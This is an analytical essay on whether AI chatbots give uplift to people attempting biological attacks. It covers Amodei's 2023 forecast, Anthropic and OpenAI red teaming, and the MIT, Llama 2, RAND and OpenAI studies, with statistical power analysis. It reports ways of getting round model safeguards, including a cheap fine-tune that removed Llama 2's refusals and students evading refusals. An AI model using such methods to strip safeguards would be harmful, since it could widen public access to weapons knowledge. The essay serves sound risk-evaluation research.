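# AI and biological weapons: early warnings, and whether to test models for present or future danger

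## How AI could help someone misuse biology, and how that help is measured

A biological weapon is a germ, or a poison made by a living thing, that someone prepares and releases to do harm. AI systems that answer scientific questions could make such weapons easier to build. In 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and others warned that systems two or three years away might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Researchers tested the models available then and found that they gave little or no measurable help. A dispute began over whether to judge those models or the ones that would soon follow.

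### Why attacks have been rare

Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched a global terrorism database for 1970 to 2019 and found 33 attacks with biological agents, about 0.02% of recorded terrorist attacks. The 33 attacks killed 9 people and injured 806. Counts vary depending on what they include. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Going Viral* counts 38 in the same database and mentions a more specialised database with 107 incidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses an estimate of roughly one incident a year, many of them hoaxes or threats that hurt nobody.

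The usual explanation for why biological attacks are rare is that an attacker needs motive, skill and means, and few people have all three. Skill is fairly common. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological sciences every year, and almost none of the recipients want to hurt anyone. Many violent groups have reasons to hold back, since a contagious disease would spread to their supporters too. Money does not guarantee success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of millions of dollars to spend on weapons of mass destruction and a virologist with a doctorate to lead the work, but its biological weapons still failed.

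Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, describes information from a model as one small step on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. A few dozen cases in fifty years are too few to show which barrier matters most. A better source of information could change a great deal if the main barrier is lack of knowledge, but it would change little if the main barrier is lack of motive.

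### Wider access, or new threats

AI might change this in two ways. It could let more people do what only a few experts can do now, or it could make possible threats that nobody can produce today. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, linked each to a different kind of AI system, and most later work keeps this distinction.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from text and answer in ordinary language. They can gather scattered facts, explain them to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed, so Sandbrink expected them mainly to widen access. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as gene and protein sequences, and predict or propose new molecules. They mostly help people who are already expert, and could increase the worst harm those people can do. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience,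 looked up a familiar protein in one such tool's database and could make little of the results. The distinction between the two is becoming less clear as chatbots learn to operate specialised tools for users. Even so, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field from September, found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirming the result in a laboratory. Most of the argument about chatbots has therefore concerned access to known threats.

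### What "uplift" means

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Those other resources, usually the internet without AI, are the *baseline*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, defines uplift similarly, as the increase in an adversary's capability over what search engines, open literature and online forums already allow. The baseline matters because a model that produces alarming text has shown knowledge, but its uplift may be zero if anyone could have found that text with a search.

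In an invented example, 2% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 6% succeed with the internet and an AI model. The uplift is 4 percentage points as a difference (6% − 2%), or threefold as a ratio (6% ÷ 2%). Both figures describe the same result, so a writer can use the ratio to alarm readers or the difference to reassure them.

In practice, people use "uplift" more loosely than this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that one RAND paper counts any gain in human performance as uplift, that the British government's AI safety institute uses the word only for help to bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for how much one model improves on another. Many studies also mark written answers instead of recording success or failure. A gain of one mark in ten is a real difference, but nobody has a reliable way to convert it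 into a chance of success.

The effect of AI help also depends on who receives it. *Novice uplift* is help to people with little biological training, and *expert uplift* is help to trained biologists. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mostly speed, breadth and a second opinion on failed experiments. They think people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. States and other well-equipped groups would gain least in proportion, since they can already do so much, though a modest gain by them could matter more. The definition of "novice" varies between studies. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in the life sciences and excluded anyone with a degree in the field. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited people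 with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, including some with no scientific background.

### From uplift to risk

Zhang and colleagues found that, on eight sets of biology problems that people solve at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a large effect, but whether it creates a large risk depends on how many people try to misuse biology and what they must still do after the part that AI helped with.

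The invented example shows how much the effect of AI can depend on the later stages of a project. Suppose the task is one stage of a longer project, and 100 people attempt it over ten years. With the internet, 2 of them get through the stage, and with AI, 6 do. If 99 in every 100 people who reach the later stages fail there, the expected number of completed attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.06 per decade, which is one extra attack in 250 years. If only half fail, the number rises from 1 to 3 per decade, or one extra attack every five years. AI triples the expected number of attacks in both cases. If it also tripled the chance of success at a second stage, the combined increase would be ninefold. The number of people who try could also rise, since, as Sandbrink noted, more may make an attempt once success looks achievable.

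In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) made this calculation with estimates instead of invented figures, for an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a group of up to five. Righetti assumed that a future AI system helps such people with planning and raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a dangerous virus by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to about 11%. The number of people able to do so then grows elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti assumes are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

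These estimates are uncertain. The 90% range around that 1% runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its low end equals the central estimate for a world without the AI system. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% with the AI system. The exercise is useful for showing where people disagree. Two readers can accept the same 10-point uplift and still differ tenfold about the danger because they disagree about how many people would try.

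### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest test to run is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a program gives to the model. Anyone can repeat it on each new model and compare the scores. But a benchmark involves no human user, and it covers mostly knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a widely used example, addresses the objection that materials and equipment may be the real bottleneck. It argues that automation and outsourcing may loosen those bottlenecks, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected damage even if other obstacles remain. These are fair reasons to run the test, but they don't provide a way to convert a score into a probability of harm.

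Benchmarks are weakest at measuring *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive written protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon, and filled the gaps in its knowledge only when the designers came to work alongside its staff. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI instructions are likewise written protocols, and that a novice cannot tell a sound instruction from a mistaken one.

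How far that applies to chatbots depends on what tacit knowledge consists of. Sandbrink distinguishes manual skill, which a chatbot can barely help with, from undocumented techniques, which someone could write down and a model could pass on. A third kind is spread across a team of specialists. Sandbrink thought AI might supply some of that too, whereas Ouagrham-Gormley holds that no member of the team fully possesses it and that it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go furthest in the other direction, arguing that models can put into words the elements that make technical projects succeed, and that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. Written tests cannot settle this disagreement, so researchers have to watch beginners work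 in a laboratory.

In expert red teaming, specialists question a model at length and try to draw dangerous help out of it. They can follow up a vague answer and notice a subtle error, which is impossible with a fixed list of questions, and a single success proves that the model can give that piece of help. Gupta and colleagues accept that red teaming is useful for finding such cases but deny that it can establish uplift across a population of novices on its own. It usually has no comparison group, and the specialist brings knowledge that a novice lacks. Guerra recalls watching models answer questions about biological attacks fluently and confidently in one such exercise. Such an impression is a good reason to investigate further, but it cannot show how much the same people would have managed with a search engine.

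Randomized trials supply that comparison. The experimenter randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, so any difference beyond chance comes from the AI. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had the internet, and the other half had the internet plus OpenAI's model GPT-4. Experts marked the answers without knowing who had used what. Even well-run trials have limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists and must guess which of their traits matter. OpenAI's participants only wrote answers. In a later trial, novices did physical laboratory work, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that the trial excluded acquiring materials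 and setting up a laboratory, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps.

Sample size is the other problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6% at the usual standard of significance, a trial needs about 375 people in each group, or 750 in all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new claims, which would take the total to nearly 1,300. All the trials described here are much smaller. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have missed a threefold effect, and showing with enough confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than failing to find one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) responds by replacing formal hypothesis tests with close description of how people work with the AI. That is a sensible way to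 learn how AI helps them, but it is less useful to a company that has to decide whether to release a model next month.

Results of every kind also depend on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI coached its participants in using GPT-4 and gave the experts a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. A trial therefore measures both the model and its users' skill with it, and that skill can improve after the trial ends even if the model stays the same.

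### Two questions about time

All these methods test models that already exist. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged from such evidence that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack beyond what the internet allowed. RAND (2024) had reached a similar finding about attack planning, but added that it had not measured how far the models fell short of the knowledge an attacker would need. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) then described large-scale risks from near-future models as increasingly hard to rule out. All three statements can be true, because the first two concern models available at the time and the third concerns near-future ones.

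A good enough trial can show what a model can do now. Predicting what models will be able to do by the time a safeguard or a law takes effect requires a trial, a forecast of progress, and a realistic estimate of how long the safeguard will take to build. If it takes a year, a developer who starts work only when a test shows danger must either hold the model back for that year or let people use it without the safeguard. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, it can no longer hold the model back.

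## The warnings of 2023

The head of Anthropic made a forecast of this kind in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), which he submitted to a US Senate subcommittee for a hearing on 25 July 2023. Several other people raised the subject that year, but Amodei gave dates.

### A claim and a forecast

Amodei's first claim about biology was about the models that existed in July 2023. He wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to see whether AI models could supply this knowledge. The models could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably", and he described this as a first sign of risk.

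Amodei then extrapolated to the systems he expected two to three years after the hearing, between July 2025 and July 2026. He saw "a substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces. That could greatly widen the range of people with the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

This forecast is narrower than it first looks. "Substantial risk" has no number attached, so one reader can take it to mean 20% and another 60%. The forecast also concerns what models could do without safeguards, so it could still have been right if companies installed them and no attack came. The fair test is whether a model from that window, with its safeguards switched off, can supply all the hard steps. The missing pieces he described were knowledge, and he did not predict that AI would provide materials, hands-on skill or a motive.

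Amodei was somewhat less careful at the hearing than in his written testimony. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes the shorter statement he read aloud. He kept the estimate of two to three years and the phrase "substantial risk", but left out the condition about safeguards. He also spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", while his written testimony referred only to widening the range of people technically capable of one. He mentioned Anthropic's own safeguards immediately afterwards, so he may simply have been saving time. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written statements, had already said that witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less.

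### The arithmetic behind the forecast

Amodei called his forecast "a straightforward extrapolation" from trends in AI training. In his testimony, he wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year.

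He did not multiply the rates together. A doubling every two years is a factor of √2, or about 1.4, per year. The slowest combination is 2 × √2 × 2, a factor of about 5.7 per year, and the fastest is 5 × 2 × 2, a factor of 20 per year. These rates compound as follows:

| | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest growth | 5.7× | 32× | 181× |
| Fastest growth | 20× | 400× | 8,000× |

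By the forecast window, the systems would have between 32 and 8,000 times as much going into them as those of July 2023. Even the low end of this very wide range is a big change, and Amodei was surely right that policy written for the 2023 models would soon be out of date.

All three factors are inputs to training, and the testimony does not show how much uplift they would produce. The evidence that abilities improve with these inputs was general. Amodei had helped document a trend of smooth improvement while at OpenAI in 2018, and he pointed out that chatbots now often told good jokes, something people had considered absurd two years earlier.

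Amodei's forecast depends on how many more steps a model can fill in with each tenfold increase in inputs, and he did not give that number. Suppose that a project has ten hard steps, that a 2023 model can fill in three of them, and that each tenfold increase adds two more. A 32-fold increase is about one and a half tenfold increases, which brings the model to six steps. An 8,000-fold increase is nearly four, which is enough for all ten steps. But if each tenfold increase adds only one step, the model reaches four or five steps at the low end of that range and about seven at the high end, so the forecast fails throughout.

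One reason to take the forecast more seriously than this suggests is that small gains in reliability can have large effects. Someone trying to cause harm usually needs many correct pieces of information in a row. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, but at nine times in ten per step, it will get all ten right about once in three. By this reasoning, a model could look harmless for years and then become dangerous after a fairly modest gain in accuracy, so the failures of one generation would be weak evidence about the next. Real projects are messier, since people can check an answer or retry a step, and better answers from a model do not remove a novice's trouble with physical work. Even so, answers that are "incomplete and unreliable" now do not show that models will stay safe for the foreseeable future.

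### Policy for models that did not exist yet

Amodei concluded that it is "important to skate to where the puck is going", meaning that Congress should set policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. Passing laws and setting up agencies takes time, so rules written for the models of 2023 might take effect when very different ones were on sale.

Amodei recommended three kinds of policy. The first was to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models, which thieves might copy. The second was a testing regime in which developers would test new models before release and at regular checkpoints during training, so that they could find and deal with dangerous abilities "before training progresses too far". Several companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House that month that they would do some testing, but he wanted legislation to make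 tests compulsory and require models to pass them. The third was funding for the science of measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, in charge.

Testing at checkpoints during training partly solves the timing problem. Testers still examine an existing model, but the developer can stop or change course before any customer has it. The amount of warning depends on how much of the training run is left, and a developer may still have to hold back a finished model while it builds a safeguard. Amodei accepted something like this delay when he wrote that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

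He also conceded that the science of testing was "in its infancy" and that it was hard to know everything a model could do without releasing it widely. This complicates his proposal that a model's release should depend on passing tests. If tests can miss dangerous abilities, a pass is weak evidence that a model is safe, and the rules need either better tests or some allowance for errors. In his testimony, he asked for better tests but did not discuss how large an allowance to make.

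### What Anthropic disclosed

Most of the evidence for Amodei's claim about current models was secret. He told the senators he would describe the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered them a private briefing. The next day, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) added a few details. Anthropic and leading biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get harmful biological information from the company's model. They used a private interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, and developed tests that produced numerical scores.

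In most of the areas studied, the model seldom produced detailed and accurate knowledge at an expert's level, but in some it did so often. Anthropic saw signs that larger models were more capable, and expected that access to tools would make them more capable still. It also found that fairly simple changes to training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect a long chain of them. Anthropic had put both measures into its public model.

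Anthropic did not publish which areas were worrying, what the experts asked, or what the scores were. This is understandable, since a list of the steps where AI helps most would be useful to people trying to make biological weapons. But it also withheld how steeply scores rose with the size of the model, the one thing that could have supported the extrapolation, so readers learned only that scores were rising. Amodei added that Anthropic had briefed government officials and research institutes, and that all of them found the results disquieting. Their reaction is some evidence that the findings were serious, though it is unclear what the officials were comparing them with.

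Anthropic framed the danger as uplift. It judged that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and do things they otherwise could not. It thought both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected the risks to become real within two to three years "rather than five or more". But the same post listed comparing models with a search engine as a very important future experiment. In July 2023, "small" was therefore the judgement of people who had spent a long time with the model, and outsiders could not tell how small the effects were.

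Anthropic was also selling the technology, and had launched its model Claude 2 that month. Amodei opened his testimony by explaining why a company worried about AI was building it. He cited the benefits to medicine and other fields, the danger of leaving the lead to America's adversaries, and his view that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI. The public therefore had to take the findings on trust from a company with a stake in how governments responded, though this has no bearing on whether the forecast was accurate.

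### Earlier warnings, and the testers of GPT-4

Amodei cited one earlier witness, Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, who had testified to a different Senate committee on 8 March. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), Matheny's testimony, listed "the design of advanced biological weapons" among the security challenges for which the United States was unprepared, alongside new cyber weapons and large disinformation campaigns. The last of its eight recommendations was to spend more on biodefence, because AI might help to design pathogens much more destructive than any in nature. Six weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny told another Senate panel of losing sleep over new biological weapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses".

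Matheny presented no experiment, no date and no comparison with what people could already do. Matheny's concern was new threats, whereas Amodei's was wider access to known ones. Amodei called the two concerns similar, and they do require some of the same defences, but evidence for one does not support the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, says the company began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. Their fields ranged from law and education to chemistry and biological risk, and only some of them tested whether early versions would help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), suggested that OpenAI was the first to cite NATO's definition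 of weapons proliferation in a software launch announcement.

The weapons testers ran a comparison that Anthropic had only proposed, putting the same set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was the model's ability to find obscure public information quickly and make it understandable to a non-expert.

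This baseline is real but informal. The system card does not report how many questions or testers there were, or how often the saving was large, and it groups the four kinds of weapon together, so the hours saved may not have been on biology. OpenAI thought the information would be most useful to people without scientific training, but specialists did the timing, and they are better than novices at noticing wrong answers. GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or mistaken in ways that could set an attacker back, and mistakes were more common in longer answers. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, which was closer to what Matheny feared. OpenAI added that a weapons project needs more than information, and that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough.

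Much of this early work was not public. Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum in December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been helping the developers of leading models since February with red teaming and controlled experiments on biological misuse.

### Experiments with students and volunteers

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first public demonstration with non-scientists, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in the sciences, had one hour to ask chatbots how someone might obtain a germ that could cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, limited to 25 questions, and several other chatbots. By the end, the chatbots had named some candidates and outlined in general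 terms how a person might get them. The chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but this did not delay the students for long.

Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots will make pandemic germs widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. The exercise was too limited to support such a strong conclusion. No group attempted the same task without chatbots, and the students could use search engines on their own devices throughout, so nobody can tell how much of what they learned depended on AI. The evidence is what each group reported at the end of the hour, and nobody tested whether any student could have acted on the advice. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise and "not a rigorous set" of experiments, and they agree that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They attribute this mainly to how little is publicly known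 about which germs would cause one. They also thought that published laboratory methods were already so detailed that students hardly needed a chatbot to walk them through. If so, the internet is itself a reason for concern, and the chatbots contributed less.

Their recommendations were an early argument for acting ahead of the evidence. They wanted outside specialists to assess every model larger than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, before the public could use it. They also proposed checking every order for synthetic DNA and leaving the most dangerous publications out of the training data. They estimated that these publications made up less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

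Sandbrink read the classroom exercise more cautiously. Sandbrink's paper, which separated chatbots from biological design tools, contains no experiment, and Sandbrink called the risks it describes largely speculative. Sandbrink noted that the MIT class had no comparison group, left open whether chatbots taught dangerous subjects any better than a search engine did, and asked for careful studies of how much AI adds to the internet. The argument that chatbots could help weapons makers drew on history. Past weapons programmes had failed partly because the people in charge misunderstood something basic, and in June 2023 ChatGPT could readily explain one point that may have defeated Aum Shinrikyo's chief scientist. The example is suggestive, but it compares a chatbot with what one man knew decades ago, and a fair test would compare it with what the same man could look up today.

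Even so, Sandbrink thought it prudent to assess models before release and to prepare safeguards, because AI might advance quickly and unpredictably. Amodei took a similar position, wanting to act on the next models even if the evidence about current ones was thin, though Sandbrink, unlike Amodei, gave no date.

The last of the year's experiments was the most openly about the future. In October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* what would happen if developers kept releasing open-weight models. Soice was a co-author, and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt was the senior author of both papers, so they are better read as one group's developing argument than as two independent warnings. Amodei had raised the same worry in July, that malicious people might adapt open models once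 the models became powerful enough.

Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each worked with both the original version of Meta's Llama 2, the largest open-weight model of the time, and a version altered so that it no longer refused dangerous requests. The participants played the part of a terrorist seeking a historical pandemic virus, and the organisers told them to be blatant about their intentions. They reasoned that a 2023 model would refuse only the most obvious requests, whereas a well-protected future model would refuse subtle ones too, so obvious requests to the old model could stand in for any dangerous request to the new one.

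The original model nearly always refused to help, while the altered one nearly always tried to. After one to three hours, no participant had enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The researchers, who knew which answers to ignore, could get all the key information from the altered model. They estimated that the alteration had cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original.

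This experiment compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them. It shows convincingly that a developer who publishes a model cannot rely on its refusals. It does not measure uplift, because participants were free to search the web and no group had the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, only that models make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. That is plausible, but they had not tested whether people find the information faster or understand it more easily with a model than with the internet alone.

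They acknowledged that current models had arguably not crossed the point at which publishing them did more harm than good, but wrote, "Future models will." They based this prediction on the general record of improvement in AI, much as Amodei had, but without his growth rates or his timeline of two to three years. They also proposed that developers who publish a model, or fail to protect it from theft, should be liable for any catastrophe it helps to cause and should have to carry insurance against one. A colleague of some of them, jefftk (2023), complained in *Public Weights?* that the researchers had not decided which argument they were making, and other critics soon objected to the missing comparison.

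By then, RAND and OpenAI were preparing experiments with control groups. OpenAI cited the GPT-4 system card and the work of Gopal and colleagues as showing that people can get models to share information about biological threats, and set out to measure uplift instead.

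## What studies of GPT-4-level models found

In January 2024, about a week apart, RAND and OpenAI published the first controlled studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Both compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. How reassuring these results are depends mostly on the sample sizes, which were small.

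### RAND's red teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers in four scenarios, which involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, another had the internet and a chatbot that the report calls LLM A, and the third had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B.

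Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for an attack, and nobody did any laboratory work. The researchers aimed to give every team a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well.

Four biologists and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless), the biologists on whether the biology would work and the security experts on whether the operation would. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. A plan with a 5 for one half and a 1 for the other gets 2.2, whereas an ordinary average would give it 3. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either half of it fails.

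| | Average viability | Difference from internet alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. The judges did not consider any of the 12 plans workable. The best scored 5.11, and "satisfactory" plans start at 7 on the scale.

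The chatbots' safeguards explain part of this. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and several teams using it gave up and went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues did not test a model without safeguards, so their result is about chatbots as companies offered them to the public in the summer of 2023, but Amodei's forecast was about what models could do without safeguards. The report does not name the two models. Gupta and colleagues later described the study as a test of GPT-4, but only the date suggests that the chatbots were of about that level.

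Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on the same scenario. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, and its plan got the highest score, 5.24. However, only four judges scored that plan, and it didn't go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the high score to the team's careful reading of the academic literature, and concluded that neither the chatbot nor the team's skill with it had contributed much.

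The researchers took this to mean that a team's make-up matters more than whether it has a chatbot. That seems right, but it weakens their main comparison. If teams differ this much for reasons unrelated to AI, comparing eight teams with four can detect only a very large effect. The study also didn't measure how much a chatbot helps novices, because no inexperienced team worked with the internet alone.

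### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested individuals for up to five hours, whereas RAND had tested teams for weeks. OpenAI's trial included 50 expert biologists with professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks, which covered the stages from first idea to release of a biological agent. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and chose a different agent for each so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan.

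Gryphon's specialists marked each answer out of 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out). With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant.

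The gains in completeness may be partly an illusion, since chatbots write at length and people using a browser don't note down every detail they find. OpenAI also scored the answers for originality, which was low in every group, and recorded how long people took. GPT-4 did not make them faster, which is a little surprising because some of the specialists who tested it before its release had reported saving hours.

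What matters most is whether anyone did well enough to be dangerous, and averages can hide that. Only a score of 10 meant that someone had got a whole stage right, but OpenAI thought that scores close to 10 were worrying too. It set its level of concern at 8 and counted how many people reached it on each task. The number was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results, while hardly anyone reached 9 on most tasks. The choice of 8 was a judgement call, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

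Only the experts used the research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, and OpenAI supervised them in person at a secure site. The students used the ordinary version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get past its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could therefore mean that trained biologists get more out of a chatbot, or only that their version refused less often. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, a summary on an internet forum, pointed out that the study probably underestimates how much GPT-4 could help students because of this difference.

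For security reasons, OpenAI also switched off GPT-4's tools, such as web browsing and data analysis. It acknowledged that these could have made the model considerably more useful, although participants could browse the web themselves. Participants with access to GPT-4 didn't have to use it, and a few never did. This is realistic, since a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool, but it means the trial measured the effect of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

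### What samples of this size can detect

The *statistical power* of a trial is its chance of producing a significant result when there is a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Power depends on the number of people and on the size of the effect relative to the ordinary spread of scores, which statisticians measure in standard deviations. With 25 people in each group, a conventional test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average person with GPT-4 ahead of nearly 80% of the people without it.

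The gain among OpenAI's experts was probably smaller than this. Suppose it was half a standard deviation, which fits the test results that OpenAI reported. One standard deviation is then 1.76 points, and the trial's chances of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points look like this:

| Test | Gain it would detect 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a gain of 0.88 points |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a difference in either direction | 1.4 points | 41% |
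| Looks only for an improvement | 1.3 points | 54% |
| Looks only for an improvement, corrected for ten comparisons | 1.8 points | 19% |

OpenAI tested only for improvements, which made a real effect slightly easier to detect, but it then corrected for having made many comparisons, which made detection much harder. The last row assumes ten comparisons, one for each task in each group. On these assumptions, even if GPT-4 had raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, OpenAI's method would have missed the improvement about four times in five. OpenAI also tested other measures, so its actual correction may have been stricter.

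A trial would have needed 64 experts in each group to have 80% power to detect the experts' gain with a conventional test. Detecting the students' gain of 0.25 points would have taken about 780 people in each group, assuming the same spread of scores. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It had kept the trial small partly because of the cost and partly because every participant learns something about making biological weapons.

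Under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain is roughly −0.1 to 1.9 points. GPT-4 may have had no effect on their scores, or it may have raised them by nearly two points out of 10. OpenAI summarised its findings as "at most a mild uplift", but the trial was too small to set an upper limit that low.

RAND's sample was even smaller, since the unit to count is the team and there were only 12. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they could have detected a difference of about one point, but that is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. If the true effect had been one point, they would have missed it about half the time. They also thought that ten times as many teams would be enough to detect a difference of 0.22 points. This looks optimistic, because their own figures imply that a difference of that size would need about 16 times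 as many teams just to reach significance.

The published team scores still make a large average benefit unlikely. They give a 95% confidence interval of −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of the two chatbots together, and a gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan only from 3.5 to 4.3, well short of 7. But the interval for LLM A alone, the better of the two chatbots, is −1.8 to +2.0, so the data provide much less information about its effect. The average may also be the wrong measure, since an attack requires only one good plan.

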